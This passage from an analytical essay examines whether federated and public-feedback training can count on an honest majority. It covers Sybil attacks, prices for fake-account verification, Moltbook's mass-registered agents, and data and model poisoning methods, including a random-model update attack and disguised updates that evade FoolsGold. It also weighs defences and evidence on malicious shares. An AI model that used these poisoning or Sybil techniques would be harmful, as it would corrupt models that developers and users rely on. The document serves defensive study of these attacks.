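of all voters. When honest voters are unanimous, this is 50%. When they split 80 to 20 it is 37.5%, at 60 to 40 it is about 17%, and at 51 to 49 it is only 2%. Questions on which the public is evenly divided, which include many political ones, are therefore the easiest to capture.

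### Who counts as malicious?

When honest people disagree, it can be hard to tell who is attacking. Suppose 300 fans of a singer approve every answer that praises her, because they like such answers. They are honest, since each reports a real judgement, and benign, since none of them wants to corrupt the model. If thousands of other people rate the same answers, the fans will have little effect, and a filter for unusual voters may remove them. But if only 400 people rate answers about the singer, the fans are the majority, and the same filter may remove the other hundred. If the fans agreed to approve these answers regardless of what they thought of them, some would no longer be honest, though they would still be benign.

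Careless raters are benign, but their votes are not honest judgements. A random click looks like any other vote, so a rule that checks votes one at a time cannot discard it. Random clicks also help attackers by shrinking the majority. If 40 of 100 benign raters click at random and the other 60 agree, the vote splits about 80 to 20, and the share of all raters that attackers need falls from 50% to 37.5%. A developer could look for people who often disagree with the majority, but this would also catch sincere dissenters. *FedPCA* (2025) describes the same confusion in federated learning. The model fits both participants with rare data and participants with wrong labels badly, so changing the weight given to poor fits penalises or rewards both groups together.

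A robust rule may discard updates from speakers of a minority dialect, even though they are honest and benign. In parts of Scotland and the United States, people say that a car "needs washed". Suppose 5% of a phone keyboard's users write this way, and that one parameter controls whether the keyboard suggests the phrase. In each round, 5% of participants send an update of +1 and the rest send 0. Averaging these updates gives 0.05, so the keyboard gradually learns the phrase, but taking the median gives 0 every round, so it never does. Attackers trying to teach the keyboard a false phrase would send the same pattern of updates, and the median would block them too. A real parameter affects many phrases, so the exclusion is less complete.

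Activists who believe what they promote are the most difficult case. For example, 200 vegan campaigners might mark down every recipe that contains meat. Their votes are honest if raters are asked which answer they prefer, but dishonest if raters are asked whether a recipe is accurate and the campaigners know that it is. Whether the campaigners are benign depends on what counts as corrupting the model. They think they are improving it, but its developer may regard their campaign as poisoning. A robust rule would probably discard their votes if few other raters shared their view.

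The server receives only the votes. If a maker of meat substitutes paid another 200 people to copy the campaigners' votes exactly, no rule that uses the votes alone could keep the sincere group and remove the paid one. Somebody has to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate, because that cannot be determined with robust statistics.

### Grouping and personalisation

A developer can reduce disagreement before applying a robust rule. Bucketing, one such method, sorts participants into random groups, averages the updates within each group, and applies the rule to the averages. These averages vary less than single updates when the participants are honest, but one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average. With 100 participants, ten of them attackers, groups of two can produce up to ten bad averages out of 50, which doubles the malicious share to 20%. Groups of five can produce up to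 ten bad averages out of 20, or half. Malkani points out that a network of four hospitals is too small for bucketing to work.

Reweighting examples is another option when participants differ mainly in how often they see each category. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) weights them so that honest participants' gradients converge as their data grow. Attackers then distort the training goal most by putting all their weight on the category that honest participants weight least, so the protection is weakest for rare categories.

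Personalisation goes further and gives each group of similar users its own model. The majority would no longer outvote dialect speakers, and people who like short answers would not have to outvote those who like long ones. But each group then needs its own honest majority. Suppose a platform has 1,000 participants, including 80 dialect speakers and 100 attackers. Attackers are 10% of the platform, but if they all pose as dialect speakers, they are 56% of that group. Models for smaller groups are also less accurate, because there are fewer examples to average over.

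In the extreme case, every user has a separate model. An attacker can then corrupt only their own copy, but users no longer benefit from each other's feedback, and that benefit was the reason for collecting feedback from the public.

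## Why counting accounts is not counting people

The argument's third premise is that each account or device stands for a separate person or organisation. Robust rules rely on this because they count each account as one participant. If 10,000 accounts rate an answer 1 and another 10,001 rate it 5, the median is 5, whether the larger group belongs to 10,001 people or to one. The ratings alone cannot show which, and on many platforms one person can afford that many accounts.

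### Douceur's argument

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur argued that participants in a large open network cannot reliably prove that they are different from one another. A server that sees only messages can ask a trusted authority, test the participants itself, or let existing participants vouch for new ones. Douceur showed that without the authority, testing and vouching work only under conditions that large systems cannot realistically meet.

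A test can prove that two participants are distinct only if a single participant could not have passed it twice. Suppose a server gives every newcomer one minute to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop the full minute. An attacker with 500 times a laptop's computing power can solve 500 puzzles and obtain 500 identities. A harder puzzle would not help, because honest people with laptops would then fail it.

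Even this limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. If newcomers can take it one after another, an attacker with a single laptop can pass it repeatedly and collect any number of identities. Most sign-up checks have this weakness. A person who solves a picture puzzle every ten seconds can open 360 accounts in an hour.

Vouching can let an attacker turn a few identities into many. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, an attacker who holds five identities can admit as many more as it likes. An attacker can also get several identities admitted if members test newcomers at different times. Suppose 1,000 honest members do this, and a newcomer needs 50 of them to vouch for it. An attacker with one laptop can present a different identity to each of 20 groups of 50 members, and all 20 identities get in.

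Douceur concluded that if each attacker can hold g identities, a system that tolerates a share φ of bad identities tolerates only a share φ/g of bad actors. If the system tolerates up to one-half bad identities and each attacker holds 20, the tolerable share of bad actors is 2.5%. The formula understates this share, because the extra accounts also enlarge the total. Among 1,000 people, it would take 48 attackers (4.8%) with 20 accounts each to gain a majority, 960 accounts to 952.

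Douceur recognised that a test can limit how many identities an attacker has, but the limit depends on the attacker's resources. In practice, a platform therefore needs to know what resources it takes to get an account.

### What it costs to match 10,000 honest contributors

If a platform has H honest accounts, an attacker must add H accounts to control half of the total. At a price of c per account, this costs H × c.

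Platforms usually try to stop people opening accounts in bulk by texting a code to each new user's phone number. Vendors get round this with farms of thousands of SIM cards and virtual numbers that receive the codes for their customers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes an index of these vendors' prices, which researchers at Cambridge launched in December 2025. The table uses average prices from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, based on data for the year to July 2025.

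| Where the buyer wants an account | Price of one verification | Price of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| X or Instagram, worldwide | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Telegram, worldwide | $0.89 | $8,900 |
| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 | $10,200 |

An attacker often needs fewer than half of the accounts. If 10,000 honest raters split 60 to 40 over an answer, just over 2,000 accounts can reverse the result, for about $200 at the British price. Scale gives only modest protection, because matching a million honest accounts would cost about $100,000 at the same price, and vendors keep millions of British and American verifications in stock. Vendors also sell verifications for AI services. COTSI's *Methodology*, the index's technical description, includes OpenAI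 among the platforms covered.

The actual cost would be higher, because these prices cover only the text message. An attacker also needs software to run the accounts and internet addresses that don't reveal them as fake. Verification can also fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, only 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor, compared with over 90% with another. If the buyer had to pay for failed attempts, a 21% success rate would raise the cost from $2,600 to about $12,400. A large order might also push up the price. In the month before national elections, the price of verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, probably because demand increased.

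Even if the true cost were ten times the British figure, many companies and some individuals could afford the $10,000. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the Cambridge researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Jerusalem Post.

Fake accounts are expensive in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost a lot there and rules require photo identification, which suggests that regulation can raise the price of fake accounts. But a platform benefits from a country's rules only if it requires phone numbers from that country. On Facebook, an attacker can register accounts in a country where they are cheap and use them anywhere.

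These sums apply most directly to feedback such as thumbs-up clicks, because a click costs nothing once the account exists. They apply much less to open training runs, where participants have to supply expensive chips.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion forum for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Agents could post, comment and vote, while humans could only watch. Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read the site's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, it contained 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, so a simple script could create millions.

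The average is misleading because one of the researchers created a large share of the agents. Huamani (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Wiz's Gal Nagli said he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* gives an earlier figure of 500,000. If the total of 1.5 million includes these accounts, Nagli held between a third and two-thirds of the total, and the other owners had an average of between 29 and 59 each.

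Most of Moltbook's registered accounts were idle. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted about 185,000 that had posted or commented, or 12% of those registered. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) counted 120,811 that had written posts between 27 January and 9 March. It reports that a human verifies each agent by email and with a post on X, but one person could verify several agents, since a verification for a fake X account costs about ten cents. Registered accounts far outnumbered their owners at the start of February 2026, but nobody has established how many people ran the active ones.

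If a developer had trained a model on votes from Moltbook, counting one vote per registered account, Nagli alone might have had enough votes to decide the outcome. However, Moltbook was not a training scheme, and its checks were unusually weak.

### Fake participants and hijacked ones

An attacker can gain participants by inventing them or by taking over real people's devices. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, point out that federated learning studies differ on which of these they assume. Studies of fake participants typically let the attacker control more than 10% of the total, while studies of compromised devices assume less than 1%.

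Fake participants are cheap. An attacker can run many of them on one computer with emulators, free programs that imitate a phone. But they hold no genuine data, so the attacker has little idea of what an honest update looks like. One attack that works without data starts from a useless model with random parameters. In every round, each fake participant sends

λ(θ′ − θ),

where θ is the current model, θ′ is the useless one and λ is a large number. If a parameter is 5 in the current model and 1 in the useless one, and λ is 100, the fake participants send −400. A server that limits the size of updates would shrink this value, although enough fake participants could still pull the model in the wrong direction.

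Compromising a real device is harder, because the attacker has to trick its owner or install malicious software and then avoid detection. But it gives the attacker a participant with a genuine identity and genuine data. Mozaffari and colleagues describe an attack that computes honest updates on the hijacked devices, averages them, and shifts the average in a harmful direction as far as the server's rule allows. The result looks much more like an honest update than −400 does.

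Which threat matters more depends on the service. Mozaffari and colleagues argue that Google's keyboard app and Apple's Siri have enough protection to keep out large numbers of fake participants, while smaller applications built on other companies' software may not. They also propose an attack that combines the two threats, in which the attacker compromises a few real devices, trains an image generator on their data, and uses it to supply many fake participants with realistic examples. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, likewise use the data of a few malicious participants to produce poisoned examples for many fake ones. The lack of genuine data for fake participants therefore limits attackers less than it first appears to.

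The honest-majority assumption can also fail even when most users mean well, because their devices can be compromised. The owner of a hijacked phone is a benign user, and a survey would count her as one, but her phone is a Byzantine participant.

### Looking for participants that act alike

One defence looks for Sybils in the updates themselves. FoolsGold, as Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, describe it, assumes that accounts working towards one attacker's goal will send similar updates, while honest participants with different data will not. The server adds up each participant's updates over all rounds so far and compares the totals, u and v, of every pair by their cosine similarity:

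(u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The similarity is 1 if two participants' totals point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In essence, a participant's weight is 1 minus its highest similarity to anyone else, so two Sybils with a similarity of 0.95 start with a weight of 0.05 each. Further steps widen the gap between high and low weights and protect honest participants who happen to resemble a Sybil.

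The method gives less weight to participants who send similar updates, so it needs no identity checks or honest majority, whether there are two identical Sybils or a thousand. But the server must see each participant's updates, so the method can't work in systems that hide them for privacy. Honest participants' updates must also differ from one another, whereas a median works best when they are alike. Two clinics that serve the same town might lose influence because their updates are similar. Votes are even harder to judge this way, because thousands of honest people may prefer the same answer.

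Attackers can also disguise their accounts. Suppose an attacker wants to push a model with two parameters in the direction (1, 0). One Sybil sends (1, 5) and another sends (1, −5). Their cosine similarity is −0.92, so they seem to push in nearly opposite directions, but their average is exactly (1, 0). Tertulino and colleagues found that altered updates got past FoolsGold. An attacker with only one account has no second account for its updates to resemble.

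Moltbook provides a real case of apparently coordinated accounts posting varied content. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found four accounts that wrote about 32% of the comments in the forum's early days, nearly all of them on 5 February. Their comments were more varied than normal, with an average similarity of 0.157 for each account against 0.258 for others, so a check on the text would have missed them. Their timing revealed them, with a typical gap of 12 seconds when two or more of them commented on the same post. Li could not settle whether one person or several ran the accounts, and an attacker who expected a timing check could add random delays.

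### Checking the device

Device attestation makes the attacker buy hardware. The manufacturer places a secret key in a chip inside each phone. When the phone joins a training scheme, the server sends it a random number, and the chip signs that number together with a report on the running software. The server then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and an emulator fails this check because it has no such key.

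If the server allows one account per device and the cheapest acceptable phone costs $50, then 10,000 accounts cost $500,000, though the attacker can resell the phones afterwards. Without a limit per device, one phone can serve any number of accounts. Douceur noted that such schemes still depend on a trusted authority, in this case the company that issues the keys. They also exclude people whose phones are too old or run unapproved software.

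An attestation covers the device and its software but not the data. The owner of a genuine phone can type nonsense into a genuine keyboard app, and the phone will compute a valid update from it. Malicious software on a hijacked phone can do the same if it doesn't alter the programs the chip checks.

### Credentials for institutions

A training scheme can identify hospitals and banks by the licences they already have. In Tertulino and colleagues' system, a licensing board or health ministry checks a hospital's papers and signs a digital credential with an expiry date. A shared ledger records which hospitals have valid credentials. In each round, a hospital sends its update to the server and records a digital fingerprint of it on the ledger. The server uses only updates that match a fingerprint from an approved hospital. An attacker can still create a million identities, but the server won't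 use their updates because they have no credentials.

The ledger checks took only about 1% of training time in the researchers' prototype, but fees on a busy public blockchain would make training impractical, so they suggest a cheaper network. The issuer has to do most of the practical work. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one identity. In practice someone has to do this by hand or in person, and the issuer must also find and cancel lost or stolen credentials.

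The guarantee depends on the issuer being honest and keeping its signing key secret. A corrupt employee with access to that key could approve any number of invented hospitals. The guarantee also does not cover insiders, because a licensed hospital, or an employee or intruder who controls its computers, can poison the hospital's updates. A company that owns ten licensed hospitals could send ten updates, because each hospital has its own licence. The method does not extend to the general public, because nobody licenses people to rate chatbot answers.

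### One credential per person

A proof-of-personhood credential is meant to show that its holder is a distinct human being without revealing who they are. An issuer checks something hard to duplicate, such as a passport or an iris, and gives each person one credential containing a secret. When the holder joins a platform, software combines the secret with the platform's name to produce a pseudonym. A person always gets the same pseudonym on a given platform, so a second registration is easy to spot. On another platform they get a different pseudonym, and the platforms cannot link the two. A cryptographic proof shows that the secret belongs to a valid credential without disclosing which one.

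If this works, an attacker needs 10,000 people to obtain 10,000 accounts. But people can sell or rent out their credentials, and many might do so if it seemed harmless. At $20 each, which is 200 times the British price of a text-message verification, 10,000 credentials would cost $200,000. A government or a large company could afford that. The attacker would also have to recruit all those people without anyone reporting it, which may deter attackers more than the cost.

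Platforms can discourage people from renting out their credentials by periodically asking holders to prove their presence again, for example with a new face scan. This inconveniences honest users, and a holder who is renting out a credential can cooperate with each check. If a platform accepts several issuers that do not compare records, one person can also obtain a credential from each. With four such issuers, 2,500 people could obtain enough credentials for 10,000 accounts.

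### Puzzles and deposits

A platform can make each account hard to create instead of checking who is behind it. Proof of work does this by requiring computation. In Douceur's version, the server picks a random number, and the newcomer must find values to place before and after it so that the hash of the whole string ends in a set number of zeros. A hash function scrambles any input into an unpredictable string of bits, so the newcomer can find those values only by trial and error. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, while the server can check an answer with one calculation.

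Attackers can rent servers that solve puzzles much faster than honest users' phones. If opening an account requires solving a puzzle that takes a phone 30 seconds, a server 1,000 times faster can open 10,000 accounts in five minutes. Requiring a new puzzle with every rating would make the attacker keep computing, but it would also drain honest users' batteries. Bitcoin miners accept the cost of computation because they earn coins for it, and a platform would have to offer its raters something similar.

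In an open training run, the costly work is the training itself. In the run that Lidin and colleagues describe, an average round used submissions from about 17 participants. An attacker who wanted to match them with another 17 would need at least 136 chips, if each newcomer brought the eight that the organisers expected. The attacker could avoid this expense only by inventing updates that the validator accepted. An attacker who paid for the chips could still train on poisoned data, so doing the costly work does not prove that a participant is honest.

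A platform can require a deposit, or stake, for each account and keep it if it catches the account misbehaving. At $20 per account, an attacker with 10,000 accounts would tie up $200,000, but would get it back by escaping detection. Borrowing that sum for a month at 5% annual interest costs about $830, which is less than the cost of 10,000 British text-message verifications.

The threat of losing the deposit therefore matters much more than its size, and the platform must be able to recognise poisoning to carry out that threat. If it could do this reliably, it would have little need for the deposit. If it takes deposits from accounts that often disagree with the majority, it will punish sincere dissenters, and Sybils who form a majority could cause honest users to lose their deposits.

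### Honest users who stay away

Every check that makes accounts harder for attackers to get also keeps out some honest people. A person without a passport, a recent phone or spare money may be unable to take part. Others may not want to give feedback on questions about an illness, their employer or their government when an issuer has their name on file, even if the platform sees only a pseudonym.

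Their absence also makes the platform cheaper to attack, because the cost of an attack depends on the number of honest accounts as well as the price of a fake one. Suppose a platform has 10,000 honest contributors and fake accounts cost ten cents each, so matching the honest accounts costs $1,000. An identity check then raises the price of a fake account to $5. If every honest contributor stays, the attack now costs $50,000. If 90% of them leave, it costs $5,000, and if 99% leave, it costs $500, half as much as before the check.

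An operator can reduce these losses by letting anyone use the service anonymously and asking for a credential only from people whose feedback will go into training. But giving feedback is usually a small favour to the platform, and even a brief check may put people off.

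## How many contributors to real platforms are malicious

Accounts that are easy to get endanger a model only if somebody wants to use them against it. The argument's fourth premise is that hardly anyone does, so attackers make up far less than half of participants. Researchers who study federated learning on phones have argued for this in detail, and they estimate that the malicious share is hundreds or thousands of times smaller than one-half. Open websites have a much worse record with fake and automated accounts, but their figures rarely measure how many people are trying to poison a model.

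### The cost of hijacking phones

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022; first released in 2021) was the leading statement of the optimistic view at the time. Its main example is Google's keyboard app, Gboard. Two of its four authors worked at Google, so they knew such systems well but also had a stake in the answer.

Earlier studies had assumed that attackers controlled 20% to 50% of participants. The keyboard app Gboard had about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would take 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a cheap phone at about $25, so buying that many would cost $6.25 billion. An attacker could instead rent a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one controller, or slip malicious code into a popular app. Either way, the attacker would have to hide from security software and pay skilled engineers to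 keep the malicious code working as Gboard changed. Engineers with that much access to other people's phones could steal bank logins or commit advertising fraud instead.

An insider at the company that makes the app might more easily reach a share above 10%. But Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such a person could probably also control the server, and robust aggregation does not protect against a corrupt server.

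"Back to the Drawing Board" (Shejwalkar et al., 2022) concludes that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.01% of the devices in a federated learning system for model poisoning, and 0.1% for data poisoning. The limit for model poisoning is lower because the attacker has to break into each phone to alter the update it sends, whereas a data poisoner only has to feed the phone bad examples. On Gboard, with about a billion installations, these shares would still amount to 100,000 and one million phones, respectively.

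The two limits come from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, including a Google workshop, so they are informed judgements, not counts of real attackers. They also depend on the size of the service. An attacker who adds 2,500 phones to an app with 10,000 honest users controls 20% of all participants, and the phones cost only $62,500.

Shejwalkar and colleagues state that they assume adequate protection against Sybil attacks. They argue that a provider that finds millions of fake accounts should improve its checks on devices before it uses federated learning. To illustrate the danger, they cite a 2019 CNN report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year. Their case for the fourth premise therefore assumes the third, because the low shares they give are for hijacked devices on a service that has already kept out fake ones.

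### Testing the small shares

To find out what so few attackers could do, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated training with 1,000 to 34,000 participants, compared with 50 to 100 in earlier studies. The server picked a few dozen of them at random in each round. The attacks were untargeted. The table gives accuracy in percent when the server simply averaged the updates.

| Task | Participants | Picked per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
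|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shoppers' purchases | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded from these results that even plain averaging is "highly robust" in practice. That is hard to reconcile with the last column, where accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10 points. Elsewhere they say that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a commercial service. They also give inconsistent figures for handwriting, reporting in another passage a loss of about two points from model poisoning and five from data poisoning. The photograph result cannot describe a whole number of attackers, because 0.01% of 1,000 participants is a tenth of a participant.

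Plain averaging withstood the attacks mainly because the server seldom picked an attacker. With 50 participants per round and a malicious share of 0.01%, about one round in 200 includes an attacker. But Shejwalkar and colleagues note that real services may combine up to 5,000 updates per round. At the same malicious share, about 39% of those rounds would include an attacker, and a single doctored update can ruin a plain average. Their result for averaging may therefore not hold for the largest services, where their cost argument is strongest.

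The evidence is much stronger when the server also limits the size of updates. With this simple defence, no attack at the realistic shares reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point, and in most settings the same was true with 1% of participants malicious. The trimmed mean did equally well. When training ran for 5,000 rounds with ten times the realistic share of model poisoners, accuracy did not fall with the trimmed mean and fell by less than five points with the size limit.

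Capping the number of examples per participant helps against data poisoning. In the experiments behind the table, each data poisoner used 20,000 to 50,000 examples, while an honest participant in the handwriting and photograph tasks held about 20 to 50. When each attacker was limited to 100 times as many examples as an honest participant, the attacks had a negligible effect on these two tasks with attackers making up as much as 1% of participants.

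This evidence gives good reason to think that a very large phone app can withstand crude sabotage if it checks devices and limits updates. But the evidence concerns attacks that make a model worse in general, and targeted attacks can succeed with fewer participants.

### Later estimates

Later researchers mostly agree that 20% is too high for a large service, but they disagree about what is realistic. In *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023), two of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, call 20% unreasonable in practice. They limit this claim to huge services such as Gboard and Apple's Siri, and argue that attackers can effectively poison small and medium-sized services, for example by tampering with the network connections between participants and server.

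In their experiments, when 20% of participants were malicious, a model trained with the trimmed mean still recognised handwritten digits with 96.7% accuracy, down from 98.7%. Accuracy fell from 82% to 65% on the harder task of recognising letters as well as digits, and from 82% to 50% on photographs. These results suggest that a standard robust rule gives limited help to a small service that cannot keep its malicious share well below 20%, even if most of its participants are honest.

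In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also reject the assumption that 20% to 50% of contributors are malicious, but they treat 1% to 10% as realistic. These shares are ten to a thousand times the limits in the earlier paper. They tested published attacks under these conditions, without any robust defence, and found that several lost their effect or became unstable from round to round.

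Their supporting argument that an attack lasting five rounds is "almost impossible" is too optimistic. They reason that a server picking 10% of participants at random has only a 0.001% chance of picking a given participant five times in a row. But an attacker who controls several participants needs the server to pick only one of them in each round. If 10 of 100 participants are malicious, the server picks at least one in about 67% of rounds, and the chance that it does so five rounds in a row is about 13%.

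*XFED* (2026) estimates that an attacker must control around 20% of the participants in a real system to succeed, and it describes why controlling that many hijacked devices is difficult. Phones join and leave unpredictably, and the whole attack can end if someone discovers the central computer that gives them orders. These obstacles matter much less to an attacker who creates fake participants instead of hijacking real devices.

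Research on fake participants disputes the cost argument. *MPAF* (2022) and Mozaffari and colleagues both consider fake participants cheaper than hijacked ones. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) gives the example of Google's next-word prediction on Android, which an attacker could join with phones simulated on a laptop. According to *XFED*, however, verification can limit such attacks. The disagreement is largely about whether a service verifies devices. A service that doesn't verify them has little reason to expect a malicious share as low as 0.01%, because that estimate assumes the attacker needs real phones.

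Many developers rely on the share of malicious contributors being small, whether or not they have checked it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues surveyed nine federated learning platforms from industry and found that seven listed no protection against poisoning. Academic defences such as Shome and Eiers's, by contrast, are designed to handle any malicious share below one-half.

The lack of well-known attacks on phone keyboards is only weak evidence that few people attempt them, because an attack that nobody notices doesn't appear in the public record. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that a provider whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%. They add that a competitor would benefit from such a loss.

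### Four different things to count

Open websites publish more figures than phone apps do, but the figures measure different things. An automated account is one that software runs, and it may be harmless, like a bot that posts flood warnings. A fake account misrepresents who is behind it, even if a person writes every word. Coordinated accounts act together, and they may all belong to real people, like the singer's fans in the earlier example. Poisoning requires none of these, since one real person with one genuine account can attempt it.

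An account can belong to one of these groups without belonging to the others. A fake profile used for romance scams has no effect on a model unless a developer trains on its messages, in which case the scammer may corrupt the model without intending to. Counts of fake accounts are therefore more useful for estimating how many accounts a determined attacker could get past a platform's checks than for estimating how many contributors are poisoners.

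### Fake accounts on Facebook

Facebook's figures come from three stages. Meta, its owner, blocks some fake accounts during registration, removes others after registration, and misses the rest.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts fake accounts that the company acted against after they were created, often within minutes. It excludes the millions of attempts to create fake accounts that Meta says it blocks every day. Meta (2026) reports acting against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active users in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth.

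The number of removals reflects how hard people try to get in rather than how many people try, because a spammer who loses an account and opens another one 50 times adds 50 to the total. Some of the removed accounts may also be genuine. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of all enforcement on Facebook at about 91%, which implies that roughly one action in eleven was a mistake, though precision for fake accounts alone may differ.

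The estimate of 5% matters most for the honest-majority assumption. Even if every one of those fake accounts were trying to poison a model, they would be a tenth of the number needed to reach half. Facebook's figures therefore support the premise that malicious contributors make up less than half of the total. But 5% is 50 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning on phones and 500 times their limit for model poisoning, so their ranges do not carry over to ordinary social media accounts.

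The estimate may also be too low, because a fake account that fools Meta's checks may fool whoever compiles the estimate too. Social Media Today notes that many people doubt the 4% figure because they come across so many fake profiles. It calculates that 4% of the 3.54 billion people who use Meta's apps would be more than 140 million profiles, although Meta's percentage covers only Facebook. Later percentages may not be directly comparable, since Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that the company will use AI to help measure how common violations are.

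The 5% is also what remains after extensive enforcement. In six months, Meta acted against about 1.8 billion fake accounts, equal to half the number of people who use its apps. Without enforcement, spammers would have created fewer accounts, because they would not have needed to replace the ones they lost. Even so, a new platform with a few hundred thousand users and a small security team cannot assume that its share of fake accounts will be anywhere near as low as Facebook's.

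### Impersonators and coordinated networks

Counts of particular kinds of abuse are smaller, and they vary with the definition. The Macedonian news site Meta.mk reported in *Мета избриша 10 милиони Фејсбук профили* (2025) that in the first half of 2025 Facebook's owner, Meta, removed about 10 million profiles that impersonated major content producers. In the same period, the company acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam and inauthentic behaviour, for example by showing their comments to fewer people.

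A year later, the Indonesian newspaper JawaPos reported in *Meta Kerahkan AI untuk Berburu Penipu Digital, 120 Juta Akun Palsu Dihapus* (2026) that Meta had removed more than 120 million accounts, pages and groups for misusing someone's identity between January and mid-May 2026. This figure includes pages and groups, and it covers people posing as brands, celebrities and professionals on several apps, so it does not mean that impersonation rose twelvefold.

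Meta also removes networks of accounts that work together. Its December 2025 report on inauthentic behaviour describes one network that posted fake rental listings to cheat people looking for affordable housing (Meta, 2025). The people behind it wanted money, and nothing in the description suggests an interest in training data. But they had a stock of accounts and a way of directing them, which are the main things a poisoner needs. If a chatbot learned from public ratings and someone paid for good ratings of a product, such a network could quickly switch to posting them.

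Even a good count of malicious networks would not show how much they contribute, and a small network can produce a large share of a platform's content. The four apparently coordinated accounts on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, wrote about a third of its early comments. Statistics on AI misuse do not show how many contributors are malicious either. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), for example, includes observations on people who try to use the company's AI for cyberattacks. They are misusing a finished model, not interfering with its training as a poisoner would.

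### Digg and its untrustworthy votes

Automated accounts overwhelmed Digg, an open platform where users share links and vote on them. The company laid off most of its staff in March 2026, more than a year after announcing its comeback, according to Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026). 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down again, pledges to return again* reports that visitors to the site found only a letter from its chief executive, Justin Mezzell.

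In Digg's letter *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), Mezzell writes that spammers immediately noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. Sophisticated bots were on the site within hours of the test version's launch. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts, built its own detection tools and hired outside vendors, but "none of it was enough". The company could no longer trust that the votes and comments on its site were real.

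Mezzell does not give the share of accounts or votes that were automated, or claim that bots outnumbered people. The number of bans is hard to interpret without the number of users, because tens of thousands of bots would be a trivial share of Facebook's accounts but could be a majority on a site with 20,000 real voters. He also blames the difficulty of luring people away from established platforms, and a company that has failed to attract users has a motive to emphasise bots. However, Chris Messina, writing on Product Hunt, another site where users vote, says that its team works on the same bot problem every day.

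Digg's experience weakens the fourth premise by showing how hard it can be to tell whether most inputs are honest. A robust rule works if they are, whether or not anyone knows it, but a developer has to decide whether to rely on the rule. Digg's staff could not tell whether votes on the site were real, even with full access to their own data and professional help. Outsiders who say that most users of a similar site mean well are in a worse position to know.

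Spammers targeted Digg with bots within hours because links from the site were worth money. A low rate of attacks on a platform may mean only that attacking it is not yet profitable.

### Tay and attacks for fun

Digg did not train a model on its votes, and its spammers probably had no interest in harming one. Microsoft's Tay is the classic example of users deliberately attacking a learning system. Microsoft launched the chatbot on Twitter in March 2016 and said it would learn from conversation. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users but did not say how many took part.

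The chatbot Tay is weaker evidence about poisoning than its fame suggests, because users produced some of its worst messages by telling it to repeat their words, which requires no training. The episode does show that people will attack a public AI system without being paid, so an argument based only on cost and profit leaves out some attackers. It gives no reason to think that the attackers were close to a majority of Tay's users.

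### Where a benign majority is likely

The evidence for a benign majority varies so much between kinds of platform that a single answer would be misleading. The table lists the main cases, with verdicts only on whether attackers are likely to control half of the participants.

| Platform | Main obstacle to attackers | Benign majority |
|---|---|---|
| Very large phone app that verifies devices | Cost of real phones | Well supported |
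| Group of hospitals or banks under contract | Known identities and legal liability | Well supported |
| Large social network with heavy enforcement | Detection and removal of fake accounts | Supported by the platform's own estimates |
| Small phone app that does not verify devices | Very little | Unmeasured and cheap to overturn |
| Open training run | Cost of computing power | Unmeasured |
| Public feedback on a chatbot | Account checks, which vary | Unmeasured |
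| Anonymous or lightly checked voting site | Very little | Doubtful |

For phone apps, the support comes from estimates of how hard an attack would be. It is strongest for hijacked phones, because breaking into millions of them is difficult whatever the attacker's motive. It is weaker for data poisoning by real users, who can easily type nonsense into their own phones. On Gboard, reaching a share of 0.1% would take about a million people, which seems unlikely for a prank. On a keyboard for a language with 20,000 users, it would take only 20, though that is still far below half.

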